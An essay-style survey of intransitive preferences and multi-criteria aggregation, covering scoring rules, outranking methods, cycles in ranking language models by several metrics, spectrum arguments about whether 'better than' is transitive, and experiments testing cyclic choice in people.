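Multiplying scores instead of adding them avoids the problem of units. If the scores were (11, 1, 2), (6, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3), the products would be 22, 18 and 6, and multiplying any scale by ten would multiply all three products by ten, leaving their order unchanged. But a product needs scales with a meaningful zero and no negative scores, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Each of the original philosophers has a zero on some dimension, so all three products are zero. The agent also still has to weight the dimensions, by raising each one's scores to some power. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think that there is often no uniquely correct set of weights, for sums or for products, and that comparisons such as "healthier than" are vague as a result.

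Aggregation is harder when dimensions are measured on different kinds of scale. An agent might measure cost in dollars but have only a ranking for beauty. Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that if dimensions fall into groups that can't be compared with each other, a continuous rule that meets conditions like Arrow's must ignore every group but one. Hedden and Nebel find this conclusion incredible for concepts like welfare, and think the theorem's assumption about how measurement restricts aggregation is most likely the error.

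A single agent's own preferences are an obvious source of exchange rates between dimensions. Conjoint measurement derives a scale for each dimension from preferences between whole options. If someone is indifferent between (5, 2, 0) and (10, 1, 0), a point of elegance is worth five points of depth to her in that range. Given enough consistent answers, one can construct scales for all the dimensions so that the option she prefers always has the higher sum.

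But answers fit together in this way only if the preferences are already complete and transitive. No scale of comfort fits the homeowner's choices, for example, because they form a cycle. Conjoint measurement can therefore find the exchange rates behind an ordering, but it can't supply an ordering to someone who lacks one, or show that she ought to have one.

Bouyssou and Pirlot extend the method to intransitive preferences, which lets them compare how much detail different rules use. On a dimension with three levels, an additive rule can distinguish up to seven differences between two options. Majority rule distinguishes three, since it uses only whether the first option is better, worse or neither.

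### Median grades

Grades are a compromise between rankings and exchange rates. Suppose the agent grades each philosopher on each dimension as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and ranks them by their middle grade. This always gives an ordering if the number of dimensions is odd, and comparing two philosophers requires only their own grades. The agent doesn't have to say how much better "excellent" is than "good". Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed a more refined version for elections, and late in life Arrow acknowledged that his framework had left such methods out.

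The agent needs each grade to mean the same thing on every dimension. If we treat the scores as grades, the philosophers' medians are 1, 2 and 1, so B comes first. After we multiply the elegance and funniness scores by ten, the medians are 10, 5 and 10, and B comes last. If the standard for each grade can vary freely between dimensions, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's theorem applies.

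Under median grading, some clear improvements also make no difference to the overall grade. Raising A's depth from 10 to 100, for example, leaves its median at 1. This conflicts with the strong Pareto principle, under which one thing is ranked above another if it is better on one dimension and at least as good on the rest. Hedden and Muñoz defend that principle in *Dimensions of Value* as the starting point for any systematic account of how dimensions determine overall value.

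### Choosing from a cycle

An agent can also keep majority rule, accept its cycles and find another way to choose. The simplest is to pick from the top cycle, the smallest set in which every member beats every option outside it. In the example of the three philosophers, the top cycle contains all three.

The top cycle can include an option that is worse than another on one dimension and better on none. Let A− = (9, 0, 1), which is the same as A but slightly less deep. Majority rule gives A ≻ A−, but it also gives A− ≻ B, so A− belongs to the top cycle. An agent that picks at random from the top cycle may therefore choose A− even when A is available.

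The uncovered set is more selective. One option covers another if it beats that option and also beats everything that option beats. A− beats only B, and A beats both A− and B, so A covers A−. None of the original three covers another, so the uncovered set is A, B and C.

Maximal lotteries also assign probabilities to the options. The agent chooses a lottery that is expected to win at least as many dimensions as it loses against any other lottery. For a cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Every margin among philosophers A, B and C is two dimensions to one, so they each get a probability of 1/3, and A− gets none.

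All these methods give up consistency between menus. The agent may choose B from {A, B, C} but never from {A, B}, which violates Sen's property α. No method that follows the majority on pairs can avoid this, because every philosopher on the full menu loses to another one head to head.

### Outranking methods and engineering design

Arrow returned to the subject in a 1986 book with Hervé Raynaud on industrial decisions with several criteria. By then, decision analysts were already using outranking methods, which compare options in pairs and don't require a detailed account of trade-offs. Bernard Roy introduced the best-known family, ELECTRE, in 1968. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2014), in *A consolidated approach to the axiomatization of outranking relations*, describe a modern version of its first method, in which X outranks Y if two conditions hold:

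- The dimensions on which X is at least as good as Y carry a large enough share of the total weight.
- X is not unacceptably worse than Y on any dimension.

Suppose the three dimensions have equal weight, the required share is 60%, and a deficit of more than eight points on any dimension is a veto. A outranks B and B outranks C, each on two of the three dimensions. C is also ahead of A on two dimensions, but it is ten points behind on depth, so the veto prevents it from outranking A. This breaks the cycle but leaves A and C unranked against each other, so the relation is neither complete nor transitive.

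Outranking methods therefore need a second step to turn the pairwise results into a ranking or a shortlist. Here the analyst might recommend A, since nothing outranks it. Bouyssou and Pirlot attribute the need for this step to Arrow's theorem and regard it as a limitation that refining the first step cannot remove.

The engineers Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson argued in 1999 that the theorem doesn't affect design, because engineering requirements are usually single-peaked. Gaertner answers with an example of four machines, which I'll label P to S from least to most powerful.

 

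Weight ranks them P ≻ Q ≻ R ≻ S, the ratio of power to weight ranks them R ≻ Q ≻ S ≻ P, and cost ranks them S ≻ P ≻ Q ≻ R. Each ranking is plausible, but majority rule gives the cycle P ≻ Q ≻ S ≻ P. Other engineers recommend a chart of pairwise comparisons that is equivalent to the Borda count and so gives up independence.

### Ranking language models by several metrics

Developers of AI benchmarks face the same problem when they rank models by accuracy, speed and other metrics at once. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat each metric as a voter. Their data cover 23 older language models on exam questions in 57 subjects. In formal logic, three of the models have these results:

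| Metric | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

Majority rule produces a cycle when it ranks GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three metrics and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. The Borda count avoids cycles, but in 44 subjects they found that adding one model reversed the order of two others. In world history, the added model was less accurate than all 15 models already on the list.

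Most subjects contain a cycle somewhere, but most comparisons are transitive. Across 198,702 combinations of subject, models and metrics, majority rule gave a transitive result in 93.65%, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The rate is high in large part because four of the six metrics measure accuracy and nearly duplicate each other. The result was always transitive with three accuracy metrics, but only in 80.84% of cases with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, which is closer to a real conflict between dimensions.

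Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the majority ranking if it is transitive. If it isn't, they recommend looking for a model that beats every other, and if there is none, using the top cycle as a shortlist. On 80 datasets from another collection, OpenML, 40 had a transitive majority ranking and another 21 had a single winner. Of the remaining 19, 18 had a shortlist smaller than the full set of models. To choose from a shortlist, they suggest using whatever matters most in the application, such as accuracy. In formal logic, the shortlist contains all three models, so accuracy alone would decide in favour of GPT-4.

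## Whether "better than" itself can be intransitive

Some philosophers doubt that options stand in an order from worse to better, which is the assumption that makes a rule that produces cycles look defective. If A can be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, an agent who always prefers the better option will have cyclic preferences. It could make them transitive only by no longer preferring the better option in some pair. A money pump might still exploit the agent, but the loss would result from judging every pair correctly.

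Everyday choices also rely on transitivity. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, describes a buyer with seven cars on her shortlist. She compares two, drops the worse one, and compares the better one with the next car, until one is left after six comparisons. This works only if no car she has dropped can be better than the last one left.

### Spectrum arguments

The best-known case against transitivity uses a long series of small steps. The philosopher Stuart Rachels devised the first such argument in 1993, and Temkin has developed it since. Muñoz gives a version with 100 populations, based on a case of Derek Parfit's. All lives within a population are equally good, and nobody belongs to more than one.

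| Population | People | Quality of each life | Total (people × quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10¹¹ | 100 | 10¹³ |
| P2 | 10¹² | 99 | 9.9 × 10¹³ |
| P3 | 10¹³ | 98 | 9.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| … | … | … | … |
| P99 | 10¹⁰⁹ | 2 | 2 × 10¹⁰⁹ |
| P100 | 10¹¹⁰ | 1 | 10¹¹⁰ |

In a sequence of populations from P1 to P100, each has ten times as many people as the one before, with lives only one point worse. Each population therefore looks better than the one before it, and by transitivity P100 is better than P1. But people in P1 have wonderful lives and people in P100 have lives barely worth living, so many find it obvious that P1 is better. Parfit called the view that P100 is better the Repugnant Conclusion.

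Rachels's own example compares options for pain in a single life. The first is one year of excruciating agony, the second is 100 years of slightly less intense pain, the third is 10,000 years of pain slightly milder still, and so on until the last, which is 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Each option seems worse than the one before, yet the last seems better than the first.

Temkin has put similar questions to thousands of people in lecture audiences. He estimates that over 95% prefer a pain to a slightly milder one that lasts several times as long. Over 95% also prefer one extra mosquito bite a month for life, however long that life is, to two years of torture. These informal polls show that the judgements are common, but not that they are correct.

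Temkin used to conclude that "better than" is not transitive. He now claims only that transitivity, the judgements about single steps and the judgement about the two ends cannot all be true, and that each is hard to give up. Total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by total welfare, keep transitivity by accepting that P100 is better than P1. But by the same reasoning, enough people each getting one lick of a lollipop could outweigh an innocent person's years of agony.

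One can also keep transitivity by denying one of the steps. At some point in the series, having ten times as many people would then not make up for losing one point of quality. This could happen if the total value of low-quality lives had an upper limit, however many there were. The philosopher Michael Huemer objects that the value of a new life would then depend on how many people had already lived and how well, so research on ancient Egypt could be relevant to whether to have a child.

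### Temkin's explanation and Muñoz's alternative

Temkin's explanation is that different factors matter depending on which two options we compare. When we compare P1 with P2, we multiply the number of people by the quality of their lives, but between P1 and P100 the difference in quality is so large that this total no longer counts. He calls this the Essentially Comparative View. On the rival Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. Temkin thinks a number could then represent each outcome's goodness, which would make "better than" transitive.

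Muñoz replies that values can stay fixed and still produce a cycle. He separates three principles that together guarantee transitivity.

| Principle | Content |
|---|---|
| Scores | X is better than Y exactly when X has the higher value in a comparison of the two. |
| Internal scoring | An option has the same value whatever we compare it with. |
| One-dimensional scoring | Values fit on a single line, so we can give higher values higher numbers. |

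Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. Scores and Internal scoring together imply that each option has one fixed value, with A's higher than B's and B's higher than C's. One-dimensional scoring implies that we can replace these values with numbers. A's number is then greater than C's, so A is better than C. Temkin avoids this result by rejecting Internal scoring. Muñoz shows that one can instead keep Internal scoring and reject One-dimensional scoring.

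He gives each population a pair of numbers, its average quality and its total. P1 is (100, 10¹³) and P100 is (1, 10¹¹⁰). If the averages differ by 99 points or more, the population with the higher average is better. Otherwise, the one with the higher total is better. Each population's numbers are the same in every comparison, but each population after P1 is better than the one before it, and P1 is better than P100.

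This is a threshold rule, like the one behind the fireplace cycle. The cut-off of 99 is implausibly high, because it makes P99 better than P1 even though lives in P99 are almost as poor as in P100. But this is easy to fix by lowering the cut-off to 50, which also produces a cycle.

Persson (2014), in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, argued that the Internal Aspects View allows intransitivity, because differences too small to affect an outcome's value can add up to a difference that does affect it. Temkin was not persuaded. Handfield argues that even the Essentially Comparative View gives critics of transitivity little support. He thinks that, on the most plausible readings of that view, comparative value is necessary for intransitivity but not sufficient.

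Muñoz's other main example involves people who exist in some outcomes and not in others.

| Person | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | doesn't exist |
| Betty | doesn't exist | 20 | 5 |
| Chico | 5 | doesn't exist | 20 |

On one view, a world is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and no world is better or worse for a person who would not exist in the other. This view can produce a cycle. Suppose Alan exists only in worlds A and B and is better off in A, Betty exists only in B and C and is better off in B, and Chico exists only in C and A and is better off in C. Then A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. The view is the unanimity rule with each person as a dimension. That rule never produces a cycle when every option has a score on every dimension, but here each world lacks a score for the person who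 doesn't exist in it, so each comparison depends on the one person who exists in both worlds.

Temkin would say the importance of Alan's welfare changes with the comparison. Muñoz says each world's value stays the same, but a person's missing score removes their dimension from the comparison. The two accounts agree about which worlds are better. Broome holds that theories of value are equivalent if they always agree about this, but Muñoz suspects the two accounts differ. He thinks P100's huge total is still a way in which P100 is good, even in the comparison with P1, where the total doesn't affect the result.

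Whichever account is right, Muñoz has shown that fixed values are not enough to guarantee transitivity. This does not show that betterness is intransitive, because that depends on whether rules like these are correct. In *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* (Muñoz 2022), he applies both approaches to John Taurek's view that numbers should not count when we can save either many people or a few. He argues that Taurek has to give up transitivity, but that this need not defeat the view.

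### What "better" means

Broome defends transitivity by appeal to grammar. "Better" is the comparative of "good", as "heavier" is of "heavy", and he takes a comparative to mean having more of a property. If A has more goodness than B, and B has more than C, then A has more than C. On this view, at least one judgement in a spectrum argument must be mistaken, even if we can't tell which. Huemer agrees, and adds that a thing's degree of goodness is a property of that thing alone, not a relation to something else.

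Temkin grants that people may use "better" in this way. But he asks whether we have most reason to rank A above B, given everything relevant to comparing them, and he denies that the meaning of a word can settle how such reasons relate to one another. Nebel (2018) replies in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* that the premises of spectrum arguments contain the word "better", so anyone who rejects the usual account of its meaning must offer another.

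Temkin has the stronger case. Even if the meaning of "better than" makes it transitive, as Broome holds, a critic can restate the spectrum argument in terms of what we have most reason to prefer, which leaves the demand that preferences be transitive in doubt. The height-and-mass relation "more ertnog than" also has the grammar of a comparative, yet it forms cycles. Broome could reply that it isn't a genuine comparative, because there is no quantity that one object has more of. But Temkin and Muñoz dispute whether goodness is such a quantity.

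### Lives that are good or bad overall

Nebel's main argument relies on the badness principle, which says that if X is bad and Y is worse than X, then Y is also bad. The argument does not assume transitivity. He imagines 26 possible lives, labelled A to Z. From each life to the next, the pleasure lasts half as long but is slightly more intense, and the pain lasts twice as long but is slightly less intense.

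| Life | Pleasure | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | about 100 million years, mild | 1 year of agony |
| B | about 50 million years, slightly more intense | 2 years, slightly less intense |
| … | … | … |
| Z | 3 years of ecstasy | about 34 million years, mild |

On the usual judgements about small steps, each life is worse than the one before. But people also usually judge that A is bad, because mild pleasure can't make up for agony, and that Z is good, because the ecstasy outweighs mild pain. By the badness principle, B is bad because it is worse than A, which is bad. C is then bad for the same reason, and so on to Z. To keep both kinds of judgement, a critic of transitivity must reject the badness principle or deny that anything is good or bad.

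The badness principle has parallels for other adjectives. For example, anyone taller than a tall person is also tall, by the same standard. Temkin offers "hairy" as a counterexample. In a series of heads, each has many more hairs than the one before but a slightly less even covering, and the final head has a six-inch bald spot. Each head may seem hairier than the one before, though the final one is bald. Nebel replies that if the amount of hair affects which head is hairier, it should also affect whether a head is hairy. He adds that nobody could want one outcome, prefer a second to it, and yet not want the second.

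Baumann responds by allowing cycles only among options that are all good or all bad. This restriction creates a problem for another spectrum of pains that Nebel considers, in which every life also contains the same three years of ecstasy. The ecstasy makes the life with a year of agony neutral, but some lives later in the spectrum are still bad. Baumann therefore can't allow a cycle here, even if the same pains form one without the ecstasy. He would have to explain how adding the same thing to every life could change which of two lives is better.

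Other philosophers, including Ruth Chang, have suggested that some options in a spectrum are on a par with their neighbours rather than worse, which would break the cycle. Nebel argues that parity doesn't help with his 26 lives. If A is bad and B is on a par with A, then B must be bad too, since otherwise B would be better than A. The same reasoning applies to each later life, so if A is bad, Z is bad too.

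### Huemer on dominance and large numbers

Huemer gives another argument that doesn't depend on the meaning of "better". Suppose each of 100 pains, E1 to E100, is worse than the one before, but E1 is worse than E100. A person must suffer either all the odd-numbered pains or all the even-numbered ones.

- Replacing E1 with E2, E3 with E4, and so on up to E99 with E100, makes every pain worse. The even-numbered pains are therefore worse.
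- Replacing E100 with E1, E2 with E3, and so on up to E98 with E99, also makes every pain worse. The odd-numbered pains are therefore worse.

The two results can't both be true. The argument assumes that a collection gets worse if we replace each of its members with something worse. Someone who believes in cycles can reject this assumption by saying that comparisons between single pains don't determine how the collections compare. Baumann accepts that similar dominance principles fail when preferences are cyclic. But people who reject transitivity then have to give up this principle as well, and most of them would like to keep it.

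Huemer also explains why P1 seems better than P100. We often judge outcomes by how attractive or unpleasant they feel to contemplate, and these feelings don't grow in proportion to large quantities. A billion years of pain doesn't feel a thousand times worse to imagine than a million years. We may therefore underrate the value of vast populations and the badness of very long periods of mild pain. This is a plausible reason to distrust intuitions about 10¹¹⁰ people, but it can't explain the fireplace cycle, where the largest number is $1,100.

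### Binmore and Voorhoeve on small steps

Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore instead looked for the mistake in the argument's steps. *Defending Transitivity against Zeno's Paradox* (Voorhoeve and Binmore 2005) compares the argument to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles never catches the tortoise because he always has another, smaller distance to run. If the reductions in pain keep shrinking, a series can go on forever without reaching mild pain. For example, intensities of 100, 75, 62.5 and so on, each half as far from 50 as the last, never fall below 50.

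Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* answers that the steps can all be the same size, which makes the series finite. People can probably distinguish only a finite number of intensities anyway. Muñoz's populations meet Carlson's condition, since quality falls by one point at each step, reaching 1 after 99 steps.

Voorhoeve and Binmore's later explanation, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, is more persuasive. They discuss Warren Quinn's story of a self-torturer, whom they call Alice. She wears a machine that runs a continuous electric current through her, with a dial numbered from 0 to 1,000. Each week she may turn the dial up by one for $10,000, but she can never turn it down. In Quinn's story she feels no difference between adjacent settings, so turning the dial up always looks worthwhile. But at 1,000 the pain is so bad that she would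 give back all $10 million to return to 0.

Voorhoeve and Binmore point out that the description is contradictory. If every setting felt just like the one before it, setting 1,000 would feel like setting 0. Adjacent settings may differ only in how likely she is to feel discomfort. At setting 10, for example, she might feel slight discomfort 18% of the time, and at setting 11, 19%. Some steps therefore make her worse off.

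In a revised version, Alice admits that a step may hurt slightly more but ignores this because $10,000 is so much money. Voorhoeve and Binmore call this similarity-based decision-making, in which a person disregards a dimension on which two options are similar. This saves effort, but they think a rational person would revise her preferences once she saw where it led.

This account fits Alice better than it fits the populations, because people can judge each step between populations an improvement without overlooking anything. Someone comparing P1 with P2 can count the lost point of quality in full and still find that P2's total is 9.9 times as large. Even from P99 to P100, where quality halves, the total grows fivefold.

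Nebel suggests that spectrum arguments may exploit vagueness, like the paradox of the heap. A slight loss on one dimension seems never to outweigh a large gain on another. If that is wrong, at least one step is not an improvement, though we may be unable to tell which. Muñoz replies that his rule has a precise cut-off, and that P1, P50 and P100 are enough for a cycle. This short cycle shows that cycles don't require vagueness, but without the small steps that made the original argument persuasive, it is much less obvious that P50, with a quality of 51, is better than P1.

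### Whether preferences can cycle if betterness doesn't

Baumann's *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) defends cyclic preferences without claiming that betterness is intransitive. In one example, Fred is choosing between a $2 slice of pizza, a $4 plate of spaghetti and a $6 saltimbocca (a veal dish). He likes the more expensive dishes better. A $2 difference in price hardly matters to him, but a $4 difference does. Baumann illustrates this with the following numbers.

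| Comparison | Taste | Money | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

This is a case of Tversky's additive-difference model, with the differences in money distorted. Unlike Temkin, Baumann doesn't need the relevant factors to change between comparisons, since Fred considers both taste and money every time. Baumann concludes that rationality requires transitivity only when a person uses a single criterion or counts differences on every criterion in proportion to their size.

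Baumann argues that Fred is not irrational, because no option is best by his preferences and he can't do better than pick one. Calling him irrational just because his preferences are intransitive would assume what is in dispute. But Baumann's argument works only if Fred's preferences are fixed. Fred could ask himself whether $4 really matters to him about 800 times as much as $2, the kind of reconsideration Voorhoeve and Binmore recommend.

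Veit (2024), in *Rationality and Intransitivity*, writes that research in biology and the cognitive sciences has found rational violations of transitivity, and attributes the debate in economics about rational preference to a conceptual confusion. These findings concern choice and preference, so they don't show that "better than" is intransitive.

If "better" only means better by Fred's own preferences, betterness cycles whenever his preferences do. If betterness is instead transitive and independent of what Fred wants, at least one of his three preferences is for a meal that isn't better. Baumann replies that a person can rationally prefer the worse option without knowing that it is worse. But once Fred notices the cycle, he knows that at least one of his preferences doesn't match what is better, even if he can't tell which. If he wants to choose what is better, he has a reason to reconsider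 his preferences, even if no one tries to exploit him.

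## Experiments on intransitive choice in people

Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have looked for real people who choose as Fred does among his three dishes. They have easily found cyclic choices, but it is much harder to show that those choices come from cyclic preferences, because people who face the same choice twice often choose differently the second time.

### May's marriage partners

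May argued that people with several criteria can be expected to have cyclic preferences. He tested this by asking 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

A is better than B on two of the three traits, B is better than C on two, and C is better than A on two. The students saw the partners in pairs at different times and could not declare a tie. Seventeen students (27%) chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Nobody produced the opposite cycle. Of the other 45 students, 21 ranked the partners in order of intelligence and 12 in order of looks.

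Majority rule over dimensions predicts a cycle in the direction May found. But each student made each choice only once, so a student who wavered would look the same as one with a settled cycle. The group as a whole chose A over B by 39 to 23, B over C by 57 to 5, and C over A by 33 to 29. If the students had no lasting preferences and made every choice at random with those odds, about 31% of them (0.63 × 0.92 × 0.53), or 19 students, would have produced May's cycle, and only about one the opposite cycle. The fact that all 17 cycles ran the same way is therefore weak evidence of cyclic preferences.

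### Tversky's gambles

Tversky had each participant make the same choices many times. He used five gambles, each of which paid a prize if a spinner stopped on the black part of a disc.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

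The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as a black sector, so nobody could calculate an expected value. Tversky predicted that some people would overlook the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize. When comparing A and E, they would notice the difference and choose the better odds. This is the threshold rule, and it produces the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ E ≻ A.

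In a preliminary session, eighteen Harvard undergraduates chose three times between the gambles in each neighbouring pair and between A and E. Tversky kept the eight who mostly chose the gamble with the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but mostly chose E over A. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose 20 times from each of the ten possible pairs, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. One of them chose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80% and D over E 85%, but A over E only 15% of the time.

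Tversky counted a person as preferring X to Y if the person chose X more than half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires preferences defined this way to be transitive. Six of the eight participants violated it, all in the predicted direction, and by Tversky's test the violation was statistically significant for five of them. One participant explained afterwards that he took the higher prize when two gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. He didn't think this could make his choices intransitive, though he wasn't sure. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

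Because Tversky screened the participants, the experiment cannot show how common such behaviour is. He wanted to know whether anyone could produce reliable intransitivity in the laboratory, and under what conditions. He also gave another 36 undergraduates a test like the preliminary session, with three sets of gambles. Thirteen met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when the steps in probability were twice as large, and eight when the steps in the prize were 10 cents instead of 25. One would expect such changes if people used a threshold rule.

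### People whose rankings change

Tversky's definition treats the majority of a person's choices as evidence of a single underlying preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, challenge this with a story about a student who meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her two places on campus. She picks the one closer to the room where she has just taught.

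| Day | Her ranking of the three places |
|---|---|
| Monday | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| Wednesday | B ≻ C ≻ A |
| Friday | C ≻ A ≻ B |

If each pair comes up equally often on each day, she chooses A over B two times in three, because A is closer on Mondays and Fridays. She chooses B over C, and C over A, equally often. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, although her preferences are transitive on every day. It is Condorcet's paradox with days in place of voters. A person who draws one of the three rankings at random before each choice would produce the same pattern, and so might someone who thinks about price at one moment and comfort at the next. Cyclic majorities of choices therefore do not prove that anyone has cyclic preferences.

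There is a limit to how cyclic such choices can be. Let P(X,Y) be the probability that a person chooses X over Y. If every choice follows some transitive ranking, and only the ranking varies, then for any three options

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality. When the person has to choose one option from each pair, P(A,C) = 1 − P(C,A), so the inequality is equivalent to P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2. The sum cannot exceed 2 because a transitive ranking can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so the average number of matches is also at most two.

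For the adviser, 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which only just satisfies the inequality. Her choices are as cyclic as random rankings can make them. If she had made each of the three choices 70% of the time, the left-hand side would have been 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, and no mixture of rankings could have produced her choices.

Choices can also break the triangle inequality without any cycle in the majorities. Another adviser in the story chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. His majorities are transitive, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. If he were drawing rankings at random, he would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. For up to five options, random rankings without ties can produce a set of choice probabilities exactly when every three options satisfy the inequality.

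### What the reanalysis found

Tversky's participant who chose A over E only 15% of the time, and so E over A 85% of the time, also chose A over C 70% of the time and C over E 60%. These proportions add up to 2.15, which violates the triangle inequality because the sum exceeds 2. Five options give 20 such inequalities, and this participant's choices violate six of them. But 20 choices from each pair give only a rough estimate of the underlying probabilities. Regenwetter and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.34, so the violations could easily be due to chance. Six of the eight participants violated at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly, even though Tversky had selected all eight for signs of intransitivity.

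In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky's own test had also been faulty because it used the wrong statistical distribution. Under the right one, only one participant's violation of weak stochastic transitivity was significant. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusion over the alternatives it considered, but these did not include random rankings.

Regenwetter and colleagues then tested 107 data sets, including May's, that pooled the choices of many people. Twelve broke the triangle inequality and four did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce. But pooling can hide individuals' cycles, which weakens this evidence for transitivity. In May's experiment, the three majorities add up to (39 + 57 + 33)/62 = 2.08, barely over the limit of 2, although more than a quarter of the students made cyclic choices. If half of a group had a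 cyclic preference and the other half had the opposite one, every pair would split evenly and the sum would be 1.5.

Their own experiment avoided both pooling and screening. Eighteen undergraduates at the University of Illinois chose 20 times from every pair in three sets of five gambles. One set was Tversky's with the prizes adjusted for inflation, another had gambles of equal expected value, and the third had prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Including practice and filler trials, each student made 818 choices. One student violated the triangle inequality significantly with both sets of cash gambles, and no student did with the non-cash prizes. That is two violations in 54 tests, and we would expect two or three from a 5% error rate.

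Counting cycles alone would have been misleading. The researchers sorted each student's answers into 20 rounds and counted the cycles of three. The two significant data sets had 29 and 46 cycles, but twelve data sets that random rankings could explain had more than 29.

Random rankings are enough to account for nearly everyone's choices in the experiment, at least with these gambles, but this doesn't show that people really choose this way. In simulations, the test detected 77% of 1,000 choice patterns that random rankings cannot produce. However, the researchers drew those patterns at random, and the cycles in real people's choices may be milder and harder to detect. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture including cyclic preferences might fit the same data, but they prefer random transitive rankings because that model is simpler and leaves less room for error.

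Regenwetter and colleagues also criticize nearly all these experiments, including their own, for making participants choose one option every time. Someone who is indifferent, or who has a preferential gap, must then pick arbitrarily, and tossing a coin for each pair of three options produces a cycle a quarter of the time. Forced choice makes every set of answers complete, so these experiments never test transitivity alone. The researchers recommend letting people declare indifference. That would help, but it would not distinguish indifference from a gap unless the experimenter also tested small improvements to one of the options.

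The triangle inequality can fail when a person's preferences are transitive, and it can hold when they are not. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) describes a person whose ranking is always A ≻ B ≻ C but who chooses wrongly 5% of the time between A and B, 5% between B and C, and 25% between A and C. Then 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which breaks the inequality even though her preferences are transitive. Someone who switches between a cycle and its reverse can satisfy the inequality, although their preferences are never transitive.

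### Lotteries built to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna suspected that earlier experiments had found few cycles because the experimenters had no good theory of which options to use. They based their own lotteries on intransitive dice, with larger prizes. A hundred undergraduates at the University of Warwick chose between the lotteries in every pair from 11 sets of three, then repeated the choices after a break. One set produced far more cycles than the rest.

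| Lottery | Three equally likely prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| B | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| C | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

With these lotteries, 59% of the participants' patterns were cycles. Someone who always picks the probable winner would choose A over B, B over C and C over A, but the most common cycle ran the other way, as did most choices in each pair. Participants chose B over A 71.5% of the time, C over B 64.5% and A over C 73%. As proportions, these add up to 2.09, above the limit of 2 for random rankings. Perhaps people preferred a safe £10 to a gamble that might pay only £3, but were tempted by £27 when the worst outcome was £5.

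One of the 11 sets was a control of more conventional gambles, and it produced cycles only 6% of the time. The other ten produced cycles between 18% and 59% of the time, with an average of 26.5%. That average is close to the 25% that coin tosses would give, but the participants repeated 68% of their choices in the second round, so they were not choosing at random.

Butler and Pogrebna's better evidence comes from comparing the two rounds. Participants gave the same three answers both times in 366 of 1,000 cases, and 117 of these repeated patterns (32%) were cycles. Cycles were more common among repeated patterns than among all patterns, whereas they should be rarer if they came mainly from mistakes. The 51 most consistent participants also averaged more cycles than the other 49 (6.2 against 4.6, out of a possible 20).

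Participants also ranked all three lotteries together, which further tested whether people draw rankings at random. Any ranking that puts B first also puts B above C, so a person who draws rankings at random cannot choose B from all three lotteries more often than from B and C alone. In the set above, participants put B first 48.5% of the time but chose it over C only 35.5% of the time. Butler and Pogrebna take such results to show that the underlying preferences are intransitive. The results count against random rankings if people draw from the same rankings in both tasks. But people may evaluate a lottery differently when they see two others beside it. That would make their choices inconsistent between menus, but it need not involve a cycle in any settled preference.

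The psychologist Michael Birnbaum replied that random rankings and mistakes together could explain the results. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, reports of intransitivity have been followed for decades by transitive models that allow for noise. Two rounds of choices can show that many cycles recur, but a sufficiently flexible model of noise can also produce recurring mistakes.

### Using the time people take

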